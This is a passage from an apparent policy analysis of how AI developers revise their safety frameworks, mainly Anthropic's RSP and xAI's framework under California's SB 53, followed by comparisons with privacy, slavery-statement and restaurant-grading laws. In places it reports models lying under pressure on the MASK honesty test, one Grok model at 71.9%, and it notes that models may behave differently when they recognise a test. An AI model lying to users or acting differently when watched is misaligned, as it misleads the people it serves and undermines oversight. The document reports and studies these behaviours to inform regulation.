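- Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This change was partly announced, because a reader would learn the topic but not the direction.
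- OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, and reduced this to a discretionary clause. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change, so it was silent.

The Microsoft example also suggests that legal minimums may lead companies to do less than they did before. California and the EU's Code of Practice both require a review at least once a year, and Microsoft cited its regulatory obligations when it halved the frequency of its own reviews.

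Zhu calculated two rates for the eight revisions that came with some account of the changes. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as unidentified, and the lenient rate does not.

| Revision | Material changes | Unidentified, strict | Unidentified, lenient | Share of changed older commitments that were weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
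| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The companies' accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the 392 material changes, and did not even mention the topic of 30%. The other four pairs, all from xAI, came with no account.

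The strict rate is more reliable than the lenient one. It barely changed when Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, whereas the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, because readers disagree about how specific a changelog line must be to count. Both rates also fell, to 49% and 20%, when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments.

Version 3.0 of the RSP shows that a company can be open about its main decision and still leave most of the details unclear. Anthropic's account runs to more than 14,000 words and explains why it loosened its unilateral commitments, but does not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its security audits from the RSP to the Compliance Framework, where the description is much less specific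 but enforceable by the state.

### Are companies weakening their frameworks?

Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments, across all twelve pairs, weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure doesn't measure how much the frameworks weakened overall, because it leaves out 173 new commitments, including 57 that Meta added in its 2026 revision. If every new commitment is counted as a strengthening, the share falls to 48% of all material changes. That assumption is probably too generous, since a new commitment can say only that the company "may" do something.

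The study also gives every change to a commitment equal weight. Removing a promise to pause development counts as one change, and so does moving a review from every six months to every twelve. A company that made ten small improvements and one disastrous cut could score well. The count is useful for finding out how much an attentive reader would miss, but it doesn't measure whether the frameworks now protect people better or worse.

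Companies described weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict count, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings in their accounts. On the lenient count, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but to be vaguer about the direction when they weaken a commitment. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the people who write changelogs may just be more eager to describe measures they have added.

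The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. The share of weakenings fell from 78% to 72%. These samples are far too small to show the law's effect, and they include documents the law may not govern. Version 3.0 of the RSP accounts for 86 of the 239 changes in the later group, and Anthropic treats it as a voluntary policy that SB 53's duty to justify changes does not cover.

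Versions of Anthropic's Claude did much of the coding. They assisted with the first pass, repeated it three times and served as second coders, while Zhu settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the commitments independently, so Zhu's codebook and judgment could contain errors that the checks would not reveal. Using Claude to help assess Anthropic's policy is also awkward. But on a sample of 50 commitments, the two second coders got strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, and Zhu published the texts and codes for others to check. The finding that companies leave about half or more of their changes unclear is reasonably solid, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

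### An empty promise or an honest revision?

A critic can argue that a promise has no value if the company drops it when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring its policy "before we reach these higher levels" of capability, so it gave up the pause commitment before the commitment could become much of a burden. It had made a similar but smaller change in May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, when it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

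But the promise did change what Anthropic did. The company says it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to meet the ASL-3 standard, and it kept those safeguards in version 3.0. This is Anthropic's own account, but the filters exist, so the promise had some effect.

Williams and Freund defend Anthropic's revision by comparing it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and invoked the exception for competitors. Relying on the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer that Anthropic drop the commitment and explain its reasons.

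Companies would probably also promise less if they could never loosen their commitments. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. If a law had penalised the late tests and forbidden the extension, a sensible lawyer would have advised the company from the start to promise only to test "periodically". Anthropic keeps its compliance document separate from its broader policy, which suggests that developers think about which promises they want the state to enforce.

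On balance, openly revising a commitment is better than breaking it or making a vague one, but it is a poor substitute for a minimum standard. The pressure to weaken a commitment is greatest when models become dangerous enough for the commitment to matter. Scrutiny can make a company explain itself, and it led Anthropic to clarify its wording after version 3.0. One clarification, in version 3.1, was that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, though it did not promise to do so.

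### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. Suppose a company replaces "we will test every new model before release" with "we will consider testing new models". Under SB 53, it could publish the new text and justify it as a move to a more flexible, risk-based approach. Under Zhu's proposal, it would also have to report that it had weakened its promise to test. A journalist could find that report quickly, and an employee who knew the company was about to skip a test would see why the wording had changed.

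Zhu would also accept a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked. Anthropic has published one for each revision since May 2025 except the largest, version 3.0. The redline for version 3.1 showed all five material changes from version 3.0, while the accompanying prose left two of them unclear. But a redline does not show which edits matter or in which direction they go, and for a complete rewrite like version 3.0 it would mark almost the whole document. A list would be more useful for such rewrites.

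The duty would add little work for developers, because they already know what they have changed. They could still argue that a change was not material, or hide an important change among many trivial ones. Regulators could check the list against the old and new texts, and the EU's AI Office already receives each update from companies that have signed the Code. The law would also have to cover every safety policy a developer publishes. If it covered only the document a company had chosen for compliance, Anthropic could have rewritten the RSP without listing any changes.

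Anthropic promises to publish each new version of the RSP on or before the day it takes effect, which is stricter than SB 53's 30-day deadline. If California adopted that rule along with the list, the public would learn of a weaker promise before the company could rely on it. The company could still weaken its promise. The list would also put little pressure on a developer that did not mind criticism or had promised almost nothing.

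## xAI: a developer that promises little

A duty to list every change has little effect on a developer whose framework commits it to very little. One such developer is xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and SpaceX bought it in February 2026, as Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026) reports. xAI renamed itself SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), but its latest framework still uses the old name.

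### What xAI has committed to

xAI has published five versions of its framework. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 10 February 2025, left the choice of thresholds to "a future version". Ten days later xAI (2025) posted an almost identical draft. It applied only to models "not currently in development", so it covered no Grok model that existed at the time. Each threshold was a placeholder, usually "X%", followed by an example.

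Some of the example thresholds were strict. The threshold on a test of practical virology was 15%, while expert virologists average 22.1%. Under the draft, safeguards were "adequate only if" a model's results fell within the thresholds. xAI planned to publish an update within three months but took six.

In August xAI (2025) replaced the placeholders with two numerical limits and dropped the "adequate only if" sentence. In December xAI (2025) kept both limits in a version it described as compliant with SB 53. In June 2026 xAI (2026) removed them.

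| Version | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control | Cyberattacks | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | "X%" on several tests | "X%" lying on a test of honesty, and limits on a model's values | "X%" on two tests | Results within thresholds, though benefits may outweigh the risks |
| August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Lies in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on the honesty test | No limit | The two limits, though benefits may outweigh the risks |
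| December 2025 | Same | Same | No limit | Same, with a review before release |
| June 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure | xAI finds the risk acceptable |

xAI wrote the restricted questions with the organisation SecureBio. Suppose a model answers 4% of them, which is within the limit. If each question had an independent 4% chance of getting an answer, a user who asked 20 would get at least one answer about 56% of the time. Real filters tend to block similar questions together, so the true figure could be much lower, but a low average does not stop a persistent user.

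The honesty test, MASK, compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with" catastrophic risk from misaligned models.

xAI soon released a model that exceeded even this limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated six days after the August framework, and the LessWrong critique gives that model's dishonesty rate as 71.9%. The Information reported the release as a violation of xAI's policy in the week that Newsom signed SB 53, which had not yet taken effect. xAI could have pointed to its own exception, under which the expected benefits of a particular type of release "may outweigh the risks" that a benchmark identifies. With that exception, the limit was closer to a guideline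 than a promise.

The June 2026 version borrows much of its structure from the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter xAI signed. It is firmer than earlier versions in some ways, making evaluations "a precondition for release", requiring a safety margin and adding harmful manipulation to the list of risks. But xAI promises a full risk assessment only once a year, even though Grok 4.6 came out a month after the previous flagship model. When xAI releases an updated model, it "may" carry out a smaller assessment.

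The June text also refers to "risk tiers" but does not define where any of them begins. xAI may have given the EU's AI Office a fuller version. A California court would have to decide whether mentioning undefined tiers is enough to describe how a developer approaches its thresholds.

The missing figures make xAI's later claims hard to check. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model scores below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but neither the December nor the June framework gives a figure for those tests. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test and 90.0% on a set of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons. The February 2025 draft had suggested limits of 15% and 65% for these tests, though only as examples. The gap shows how much discretion a developer has when it sets its thresholds later or never publishes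 them, but it does not show that the model is unsafe, partly because xAI ran the 2026 tests without its usual safeguards.

### Two competitors on the same risks

In December 2025 xAI had no threshold for hacking ability. Outside assessors had found its models less capable than a human professional, so it relied on its "basic refusal policy", under which it trains models to decline requests that show clear criminal intent. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for models that reached a level of ability it called High, which gave the Midas Project grounds to accuse the company over GPT-5.3-Codex. Because xAI's framework set no such level, nobody could have made the same accusation against it.

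By June 2026, xAI was treating cyberattacks as "a core risk domain" and had acknowledged that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help. It promised to test for this danger and filter requests, but it still had not specified a risk threshold.

Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. *Silent Revision* found that DeepMind had made it vaguer, changing "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Critics can still hold DeepMind to the vaguer wording. In 2025 xAI listed the share of its code that its models write among the facts it "may publish", and set no limit on that share. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI presents the ability to speed up AI research as a strength. According to the card, an early version of the model took five hours to work through 297 ideas for making itself run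 faster, and xAI now uses three of them.

### Revisions without an explanation

Zhu traced all four of xAI's revisions, the only ones in his study that came with no account of the changes.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| February to August 2025 | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| August to December 2025 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
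| December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

xAI weakened some of its promises in its August 2025 revision. In February it had written that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. In August it changed this to "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted. It also changed "would" to "may" in its promise to shut down a system that was making a catastrophe more likely.

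xAI's December revision, which came two days before SB 53 took effect, was small and mostly added or strengthened commitments. Six months later, xAI weakened, removed or moved more than half of what it changed. The timing fits the idea that companies make fewer promises when the law requires them to keep them. But xAI was also rewriting its framework to match the EU's Code, which would have required many changes anyway.

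The June framework contains neither a list of changes nor the justification that SB 53 requires for a material modification. Zhu looked for changelogs, announcements and marked-up copies, and found no account of the revision. This does not establish a violation, because xAI may have published a justification that he did not find, and because he counted changes to individual commitments, whereas the law's requirement depends on whether the framework as a whole changed materially. A changelog would not have been hard to write, since xAI published one for the Grok 4.6 card five days after releasing the model.

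### xAI's defence

xAI argues that general-purpose models have too many uses for anyone to anticipate them all, which makes them harder to manage than the products of aerospace engineering. In both 2025 and 2026 it described loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It also pointed out in 2025 that realistic tests are hard to build because a model may behave differently when it recognises one.

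These difficulties are real, but xAI's competitors face them too and still name thresholds. xAI also argues that Grok answers people publicly on the social network X, where anyone can criticise its replies and the company can respond quickly. That should help xAI catch false or offensive answers, but it helps much less against someone planning an attack, who would ask in private. xAI acknowledges that private use limits what outsiders can report.

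xAI's test results are a better defence. According to the Grok 4.6 card, the model refused every dangerous request in xAI's own biological and chemical weapons tests. On an internal hacking test, it complied with 6.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 23% to 36% for three models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On xAI's version of MASK, which no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, it lied in 1.9% of cases. It did worse than Grok 4.5 on one set of attacks on its safeguards, complying with 3.9% of requests, up from 1.5%. xAI chose and ran most of these tests itself, but if the results are accurate, the company takes more care than it promises in its framework.

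### Promises and care

A company chooses separately how much care to promise and how much to take. An adherence duty penalises it only if it takes less care than it promised.

Suppose that, without a safety law, a developer would test each new model for two weeks. Each extra week would cost the company $3 million more than it would gain through better products and fewer lawsuits. The public would be safer with six weeks of testing. The maximum fine for a broken promise is $1 million, and the state has a 50% chance of discovering the breach and winning in court.

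| Weeks promised | Weeks of testing | Net cost of extra testing | Expected fine | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 6 | 2 | $0 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 6 | 6 | $12 million | $0 | $12 million |

The company promises two weeks of testing, tests for two weeks and obeys the law. A fine of $1 billion would change only the middle row, which the company would not choose anyway. If *c\** is the care a company would take without the law, it can promise *c\** or less, deliver *c\** and owe no fine, so the adherence duty has no effect on its care.

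This changes if a stronger promise earns the company money. Suppose a promise of six weeks wins it contracts worth $15 million in profit, which it would lose if customers learned that it had broken the promise. If it keeps the promise, it gains $3 million after paying for the tests. If it breaks the promise, it has a 50% chance of losing the $15 million and paying the fine, so it gains $7 million on average, and it will therefore make the promise and break it. If the fine were $10 million, breaking the promise would earn only $2.5 million on average, so the company would do better by keeping it.

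A fine for broken promises can therefore protect the value of promises that customers or others already reward, but it does nothing about a company whose customers don't care about such promises.

The example is simpler than real life. A company does not know exactly how much testing it will want next year, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise less than it expects to do, which may partly explain why Grok's test results look better than xAI's commitments. Companies also sometimes make promises because their leaders want to keep them, and safety staff can use a written promise to help win an argument inside the company. The example also does not explain why xAI exceeded its own honesty limit within days, when setting a higher limit would have had no downside for the company.

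### Adding a legal minimum

If the law instead requires six weeks of testing, whatever the company has promised, promising less no longer helps. But the company still saves $12 million by testing for only two weeks, and its expected fine is still $500,000, so it breaks the law and pays the fine if the state catches it.

The minimum binds only if the expected fine exceeds $12 million. That requires a fine of more than $24 million if the chance of a penalty is one in two, or more than $240 million if it is one in twenty. SB 53's maximum of $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, is far below both figures. Adding a conduct duty to SB 53 without raising the penalty might therefore change little at a company that cared only about money.

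A court could increase the penalty by counting violations differently. If it treated each of the 28 missing days as a separate violation, the maximum would be $28 million and the expected fine $14 million, enough to make the company test. If it counted each missing week as one violation, the expected fine would be only $2 million. Since SB 53 does not define a violation, a company cannot be sure how a court would count them.

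An injunction could deter a developer from skipping required tests even without a fine. Suppose a judge can halt sales of a model that earns $10 million a week until its developer finishes the tests. If that takes four weeks, the developer would lose $40 million in sales and still have to pay $12 million for the tests. An even chance of such an order would cost it $26 million on average, more than twice what it saves by skipping the tests. But if the law required the developer only to keep its promises, the judge could require only the two weeks of testing it had promised and already completed.

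### Customers, staff and investors

If a company lost money or staff because its promises were weak, it would have a reason to strengthen them even without a legal minimum. Customers seem to have put little pressure on xAI. A month after the Future of Life Institute's panel gave the company an F, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described Grok 4.6 in terms of its performance and price, and reported that it scored about as well as one of OpenAI's best models. Some customers may still have asked about safety. But customers would share the cost of stronger protection against a biological attack, and most would gain little from it because the victims could be anyone.

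Staff have more reason to object, though they may lose. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company and SpaceX, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, resisted it and fired him just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. Neither company immediately responded to the newspaper's request for comment. The lawsuit did not stop investors from buying SpaceX shares that month in the largest stock market listing on record.

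A weak framework also gives employees less to report, because a company that promises little commits few violations. Its safety team can still report a serious public danger. But people who care about safety may prefer to work elsewhere, which would leave xAI with fewer employees inclined to object.

Bad publicity appears to have had some effect. In July 2025 Fortune (2025) criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish. xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, the same day as its first framework with real limits. xAI had already promised to update its framework, so the criticism may not have been the cause. Even if it was, xAI responded with documents that committed it to little. A journalist can more easily notice a missing report than judge whether a limit of 1 in 20 is too high.

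### Insurers and legislators

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to read a developer's framework closely and charge more if it is weak. This could reward stronger promises, and the insurer could inspect the company to check that it kept them. But SB 53 does not require developers to buy insurance, and a policy normally covers losses only up to a maximum. An insurer that owes at most $500 million has little reason to distinguish between a $1 billion catastrophe and a $100 billion one. It can also exclude catastrophic AI risks from the policy.

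Legislators can respond to weak promises by passing stricter laws. In September 2026 the New York City Council summoned Musk to answer questions about the risks of his company's AI. Expansión reports that the summons did not mean the council had found a violation. The council was considering a $25,000 fine each time a company deployed a system without a required outside validation. Such a requirement would be a conduct duty, but in the example above, proper testing would cost $12 million, as much as 480 fines.

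Competitors may support stricter rules too. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked the state in August to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". A developer that has already promised more than its competitors loses little from a legal minimum and may gain if they have to meet it. California could also require more detailed frameworks without setting a safety standard. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail among the choices the state faces.

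If xAI's weak framework led California to pass a law mandating safety conduct, every large developer would have to comply. xAI would bear only part of the burden, so it can leave other developers to keep legislators satisfied.

### Competitors' frameworks as evidence of negligence

Ordinary negligence law applies regardless of what a company has promised. If a model helped cause an injury, the victim could argue that its developer failed to take reasonable care, and could cite competitors' frameworks to show what developers customarily do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds. A developer that names no threshold would have to explain why it departed from that practice.

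In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for coal barges lost in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the forecasts, which would have led a careful captain to seek shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that common practice usually reflects reasonable care but cannot define it, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a precaution. The case concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy, but American lawyers regularly cite it in negligence cases.

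A victim could therefore argue that xAI did less than its competitors, and that even those competitors did too little. Because a court can compare a company's conduct with standards the company never adopted, promising little loses some of its advantage. Developers also have a reason to care how ambitious their competitors' frameworks are, since one company's promise may become evidence against another.

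xAI would have good replies. A framework records what a company says it will do, and custom depends on what companies actually do. Many of the promises are vague, and developers keep changing them. xAI could also use its refusal rates to show that it protected people as well as its competitors did, with or without a published threshold. The victim would then have to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if a terrorist could have got the same help from another model.

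Negligence law also deters a company less when the possible harm exceeds its assets. Suppose that testing for six weeks instead of two lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by half a percentage point. The extra testing prevents $50 million of expected harm for a net cost of $12 million, so it is worth doing. But if the developer has only $2 billion and victims have an even chance of winning in court, the extra testing saves it just $5 million in expected damages, and a company that considered only its own losses would skip it.

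xAI now belongs to a much larger company, which could give victims more money to claim. But American courts do not usually make a parent company pay for a subsidiary's negligence, so they would need a reason to reach SpaceX's assets, and SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's rule on affiliates.

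## Earlier laws outside AI: privacy policies, slavery statements, hygiene grades and pollution plans

American privacy law, the UK's law on slavery in supply chains and several states' pollution laws relied on companies to describe and plan their own conduct long before xAI published a framework. Los Angeles County instead requires restaurants to display a health inspector's grade. These laws are old enough that researchers have measured some of their effects, which nobody can yet do for the laws on frontier AI.

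### Privacy policies and the duty to follow them

In the late 1990s, few American laws restricted what websites could do with their visitors' data. According to *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014), companies began posting privacy policies voluntarily, partly to convince politicians that no further regulation was necessary. Only 2% of websites had any privacy notice in 1998, but by 2001 virtually all of the most popular commercial sites had one.

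Visitors could not easily enforce these policies. After the September 11 attacks, several airlines gave passenger records to the federal government, and passengers sued them for breaking their privacy promises. The passengers lost, mainly because they could not show that the breach had caused them any loss. One court also doubted that a general statement of company policy was a contract, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read it. Victims of an AI catastrophe could easily show harm, but hardly any would have read the developer's framework.

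California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 required commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to "conspicuously post" a privacy policy and to follow it. SB 53 uses similar wording for safety frameworks. The policy had to list the kinds of data the site collected and the kinds of third parties that might receive it, and explain how the site would announce important changes. An operator broke the law if it knowingly departed from its posted policy, or negligently departed from it in a material way.

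But the act did not limit what a site could collect or whom it could sell the data to. A site could sell everything it knew about its users and still comply if it disclosed this in its policy.

### How the Federal Trade Commission made promises bind

Most enforcement came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Since 1938 federal law has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. A company acts deceptively if its statements, omissions or practices are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. From 1998 the FTC enforced this ban on deception against websites that broke their own privacy policies. The claim that OpenAI misled the public about its testing rests on the same idea in California law.

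At first the FTC seemed able to enforce only what a company had chosen to promise. Solove and Hartzog write that the FTC "would have nothing to enforce" if a company had no privacy policy and no specific privacy statute covered it. The company with the one-page framework would have been almost as safe from enforcement.

The FTC could still enforce a vague promise. The drug company Eli Lilly accidentally revealed personal information about users of its Prozac website in an email to 669 people. The FTC alleged that the company had failed to train and supervise the inexperienced employee who sent the email, and had not tested the program used to send it. The FTC thus read a general assurance of privacy as a promise to take competent precautions, rather than a guarantee against leaks. An official could try the same argument against a developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards and then assigns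 the work to someone who has never done it.

Disclosure in the small print did not always protect a company either. Sears offered customers software that recorded nearly everything they did online, including filling shopping baskets and looking at their accounts during secure sessions. Sears described the tracking in a long licence agreement, but the FTC considered this notice inadequate and accused the company of deception.

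The penalties were weak. The FTC generally could not fine a company for a first deceptive act. From 1997 to early 2014 it filed just over 170 privacy complaints, about ten a year, and companies settled nearly all of them. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million for breaking an earlier settlement, the FTC's largest privacy fine at the time. That was about 0.06% of Google's revenue the previous year. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be a larger share of revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large.

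Settlements could also impose long-lasting duties on companies. Of the 154 orders that Solove and Hartzog analysed, 86 included terms that lasted 20 years. An order could require a company to run a comprehensive privacy programme, hire independent professionals to assess it and report to the FTC. Each later violation could cost up to $16,000. A company that broke a promise it had written itself could therefore end up with duties it could not rewrite. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer that pays a penalty for breaking its framework can revise the framework the same week.

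### From broken promises to minimum standards

The FTC also began to use its statute's other ban, on unfair practices. Even if a company has promised nothing, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Solove and Hartzog found that 87 of the complaints they reviewed clearly relied on deception and 46 on unfairness. The FTC's targets included careless data security, software designs that exposed people's information, and improper use of data.

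The FTC also objected to retroactive changes. Suppose a website collects addresses under a promise not to sell them, then rewrites its policy and sells the addresses it already has. The FTC can treat the sale as unfair even though the new policy allows it. SB 53 has no such rule, so a developer can train a model under a strict framework and loosen the framework before releasing it. Legislators could apply the FTC's principle by tying each model to the framework in force when its training began. A developer could then weaken its commitments only for models it had not yet started training.

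Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's settlements came to work like a body of common law, with increasingly specific standards and some baseline protections. Lawyers studied every new settlement and told their clients to adjust. Critics replied that the FTC seemed to choose its cases at random and gave companies too little guidance.

This history gives some support to transparency-only laws, because an agency that started by enforcing companies' promises ended up setting its own standards. But the FTC needed the power to act against unfair practices to do this, and California's Attorney General has that power only under general law, not under SB 53. The FTC also had about 15 years of privacy violations to learn from, which were frequent and mostly limited. A regulator of frontier AI cannot wait for as many catastrophes before it develops standards, and SB 53 does not require companies to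 report most near misses.

### What websites wrote

Amos, Mayer and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, collected 1,071,488 English-language policies spanning over two decades from more than 130,000 websites. They searched the policies for tracking terms and compared the results with other researchers' measurements of tracking on actual websites. The policies consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies and the outside companies involved. Enforcement against deception had not made the policies complete, and an agency that files ten or twenty complaints a year could hardly check 130,000 websites.

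The policies also became harder to read. Over 20 years they doubled in length, and their median reading level rose by one school grade. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), a study of policies from 1996 to 2021, also found that they became less readable, particularly around the time new privacy rules arrived.

Lawyers may have written longer and more qualified policies to reduce the risk of a broken promise, though neither study proves this. New laws also made companies cover more topics. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, led many sites to lengthen their policies in 2018. Websites also had more complicated data practices to describe. A visitor in 2019 had more to read than one in 1999 and still might not learn who was tracking them.

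By 2009 the FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, had concluded that "notice and choice", the system of informing people and letting them opt out, had not worked as well as the agency would like. A visitor who read and understood a policy usually had to accept it or leave the site. Legislators therefore added rights that did not depend on what a company wrote in its policy. Under a 2018 California statute, people can ask a business to delete their data and can stop the business from selling it. Voters approved further rules in 2020, including one that limits the collection and use of data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. California thus added conduct duties to its privacy law 15 years after it required websites to post a policy, and it kept the posting requirement.

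AI frameworks have some advantages over privacy policies. A few dozen people who understand the subject could read every large developer's framework in a week, and SB 53 requires developers to describe future precautions as well as current practice. But outsiders would find it harder to repeat the comparison that Amos and colleagues made, because any researcher with the right software can detect a tracking script on a web page but can't see that a developer skipped a test.

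### Slavery statements

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires large organisations to report on slavery but explicitly allows them to take no steps against it. It covers commercial organisations that do business in the UK and have an annual turnover of at least £36 million. Each must publish a yearly statement of the steps it has taken to keep slavery and human trafficking out of its business and supply chains, or say that it has taken none. If the organisation is a company, its board must approve the statement and a director must sign it. The act suggests six topics for the statement, including supply chains, checks on them and staff training, but requires none of them.

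A clothing company that has never checked a supplier can therefore comply by saying so in one sentence. The theory was that few directors would want to sign such a statement, because investors, customers and campaigners would object.

Many companies published no slavery statement. Three parliamentarians, Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, reviewed the Modern Slavery Act for the government in 2019 and estimated that 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. They also found that some companies that did publish treated the statement as a box-ticking exercise. The estimate is rough because the government kept no list of the companies that owed a statement. It also covers only publication, so it doesn't show whether fewer people work in slavery.

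Companies that published nothing faced no penalty, so silence was safer than an embarrassing admission. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but it did not do so in the act's first five years. Even under such an order, a company could comply by stating that it had taken no steps.

The reviewers recommended that the government abolish that option, make the six topics compulsory and introduce stronger sanctions. In 2020 the government agreed to make the topics compulsory, but it had not done so by October 2024, when a House of Lords committee also called for a stronger law.

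SB 53 is stricter than section 54 because it has compulsory topics, penalties and a duty on developers to follow what they publish. Under section 54, a British company can write that it will inspect ten factories next year, inspect none, and not violate the law. California also has only a handful of large developers to watch, while section 54 covers thousands of companies, so few AI developers could probably publish nothing without being noticed. The British problem more relevant to California is that a statement can meet the law's requirements while describing hardly any action, and California's list of topics does not prevent this.

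### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show viewers filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County's supervisors voted unanimously for a new rule, which took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but now they also issued a card with a letter grade. Restaurants had to display the card in their windows in parts of the county that adopted the rule, while owners elsewhere could choose whether to display it.

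Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this sudden change to study whether information alone makes companies improve. They combined inspection scores with tax records for 13,544 restaurants and with California hospital admissions. They estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B.

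A higher score can mean a cleaner kitchen or a more lenient inspector, so Jin and Leslie looked at illness. They reported that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, and concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

Few studies of disclosure had found such a large benefit. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading, according to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Officials or commentators had cited the result on illness in 61% of the policy debates the paper identified.

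### The salmonella outbreak

Ho and colleagues initially accepted the Los Angeles result. While planning a test of hygiene grading in Seattle, they struggled to design an experiment that could detect an effect of that size, so they went back to the California data. The original study used hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues obtained admissions from 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are much more common than admissions.

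One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Salmonella then declined across Southern California, including in counties that had not changed their restaurant rules. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in Orange County, which had no grades (from 20.3 to 12.0 cases per 100,000 people), and by 20% in Los Angeles (from 20.0 to 16.1).

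Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the original statistical model to the other Southern California counties as if those had introduced grades in 1998. By the model's estimate, these nonexistent grades reduced hospital admissions by about 24% to 27%, the same as in Los Angeles.

The model itself had a flaw. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illness with other digestive disorders that restaurant hygiene should not affect. The effect of grading is then

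δ = (F_LA − F_C) − (D_LA − D_C)

where F is the change in foodborne admissions after January 1998, D is the change in admissions for other digestive disorders, LA is Los Angeles and C is the comparison area. The formula removes anything that affected all illnesses in Los Angeles or foodborne illness everywhere. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison area, the changes in the logarithm of admissions were as follows.

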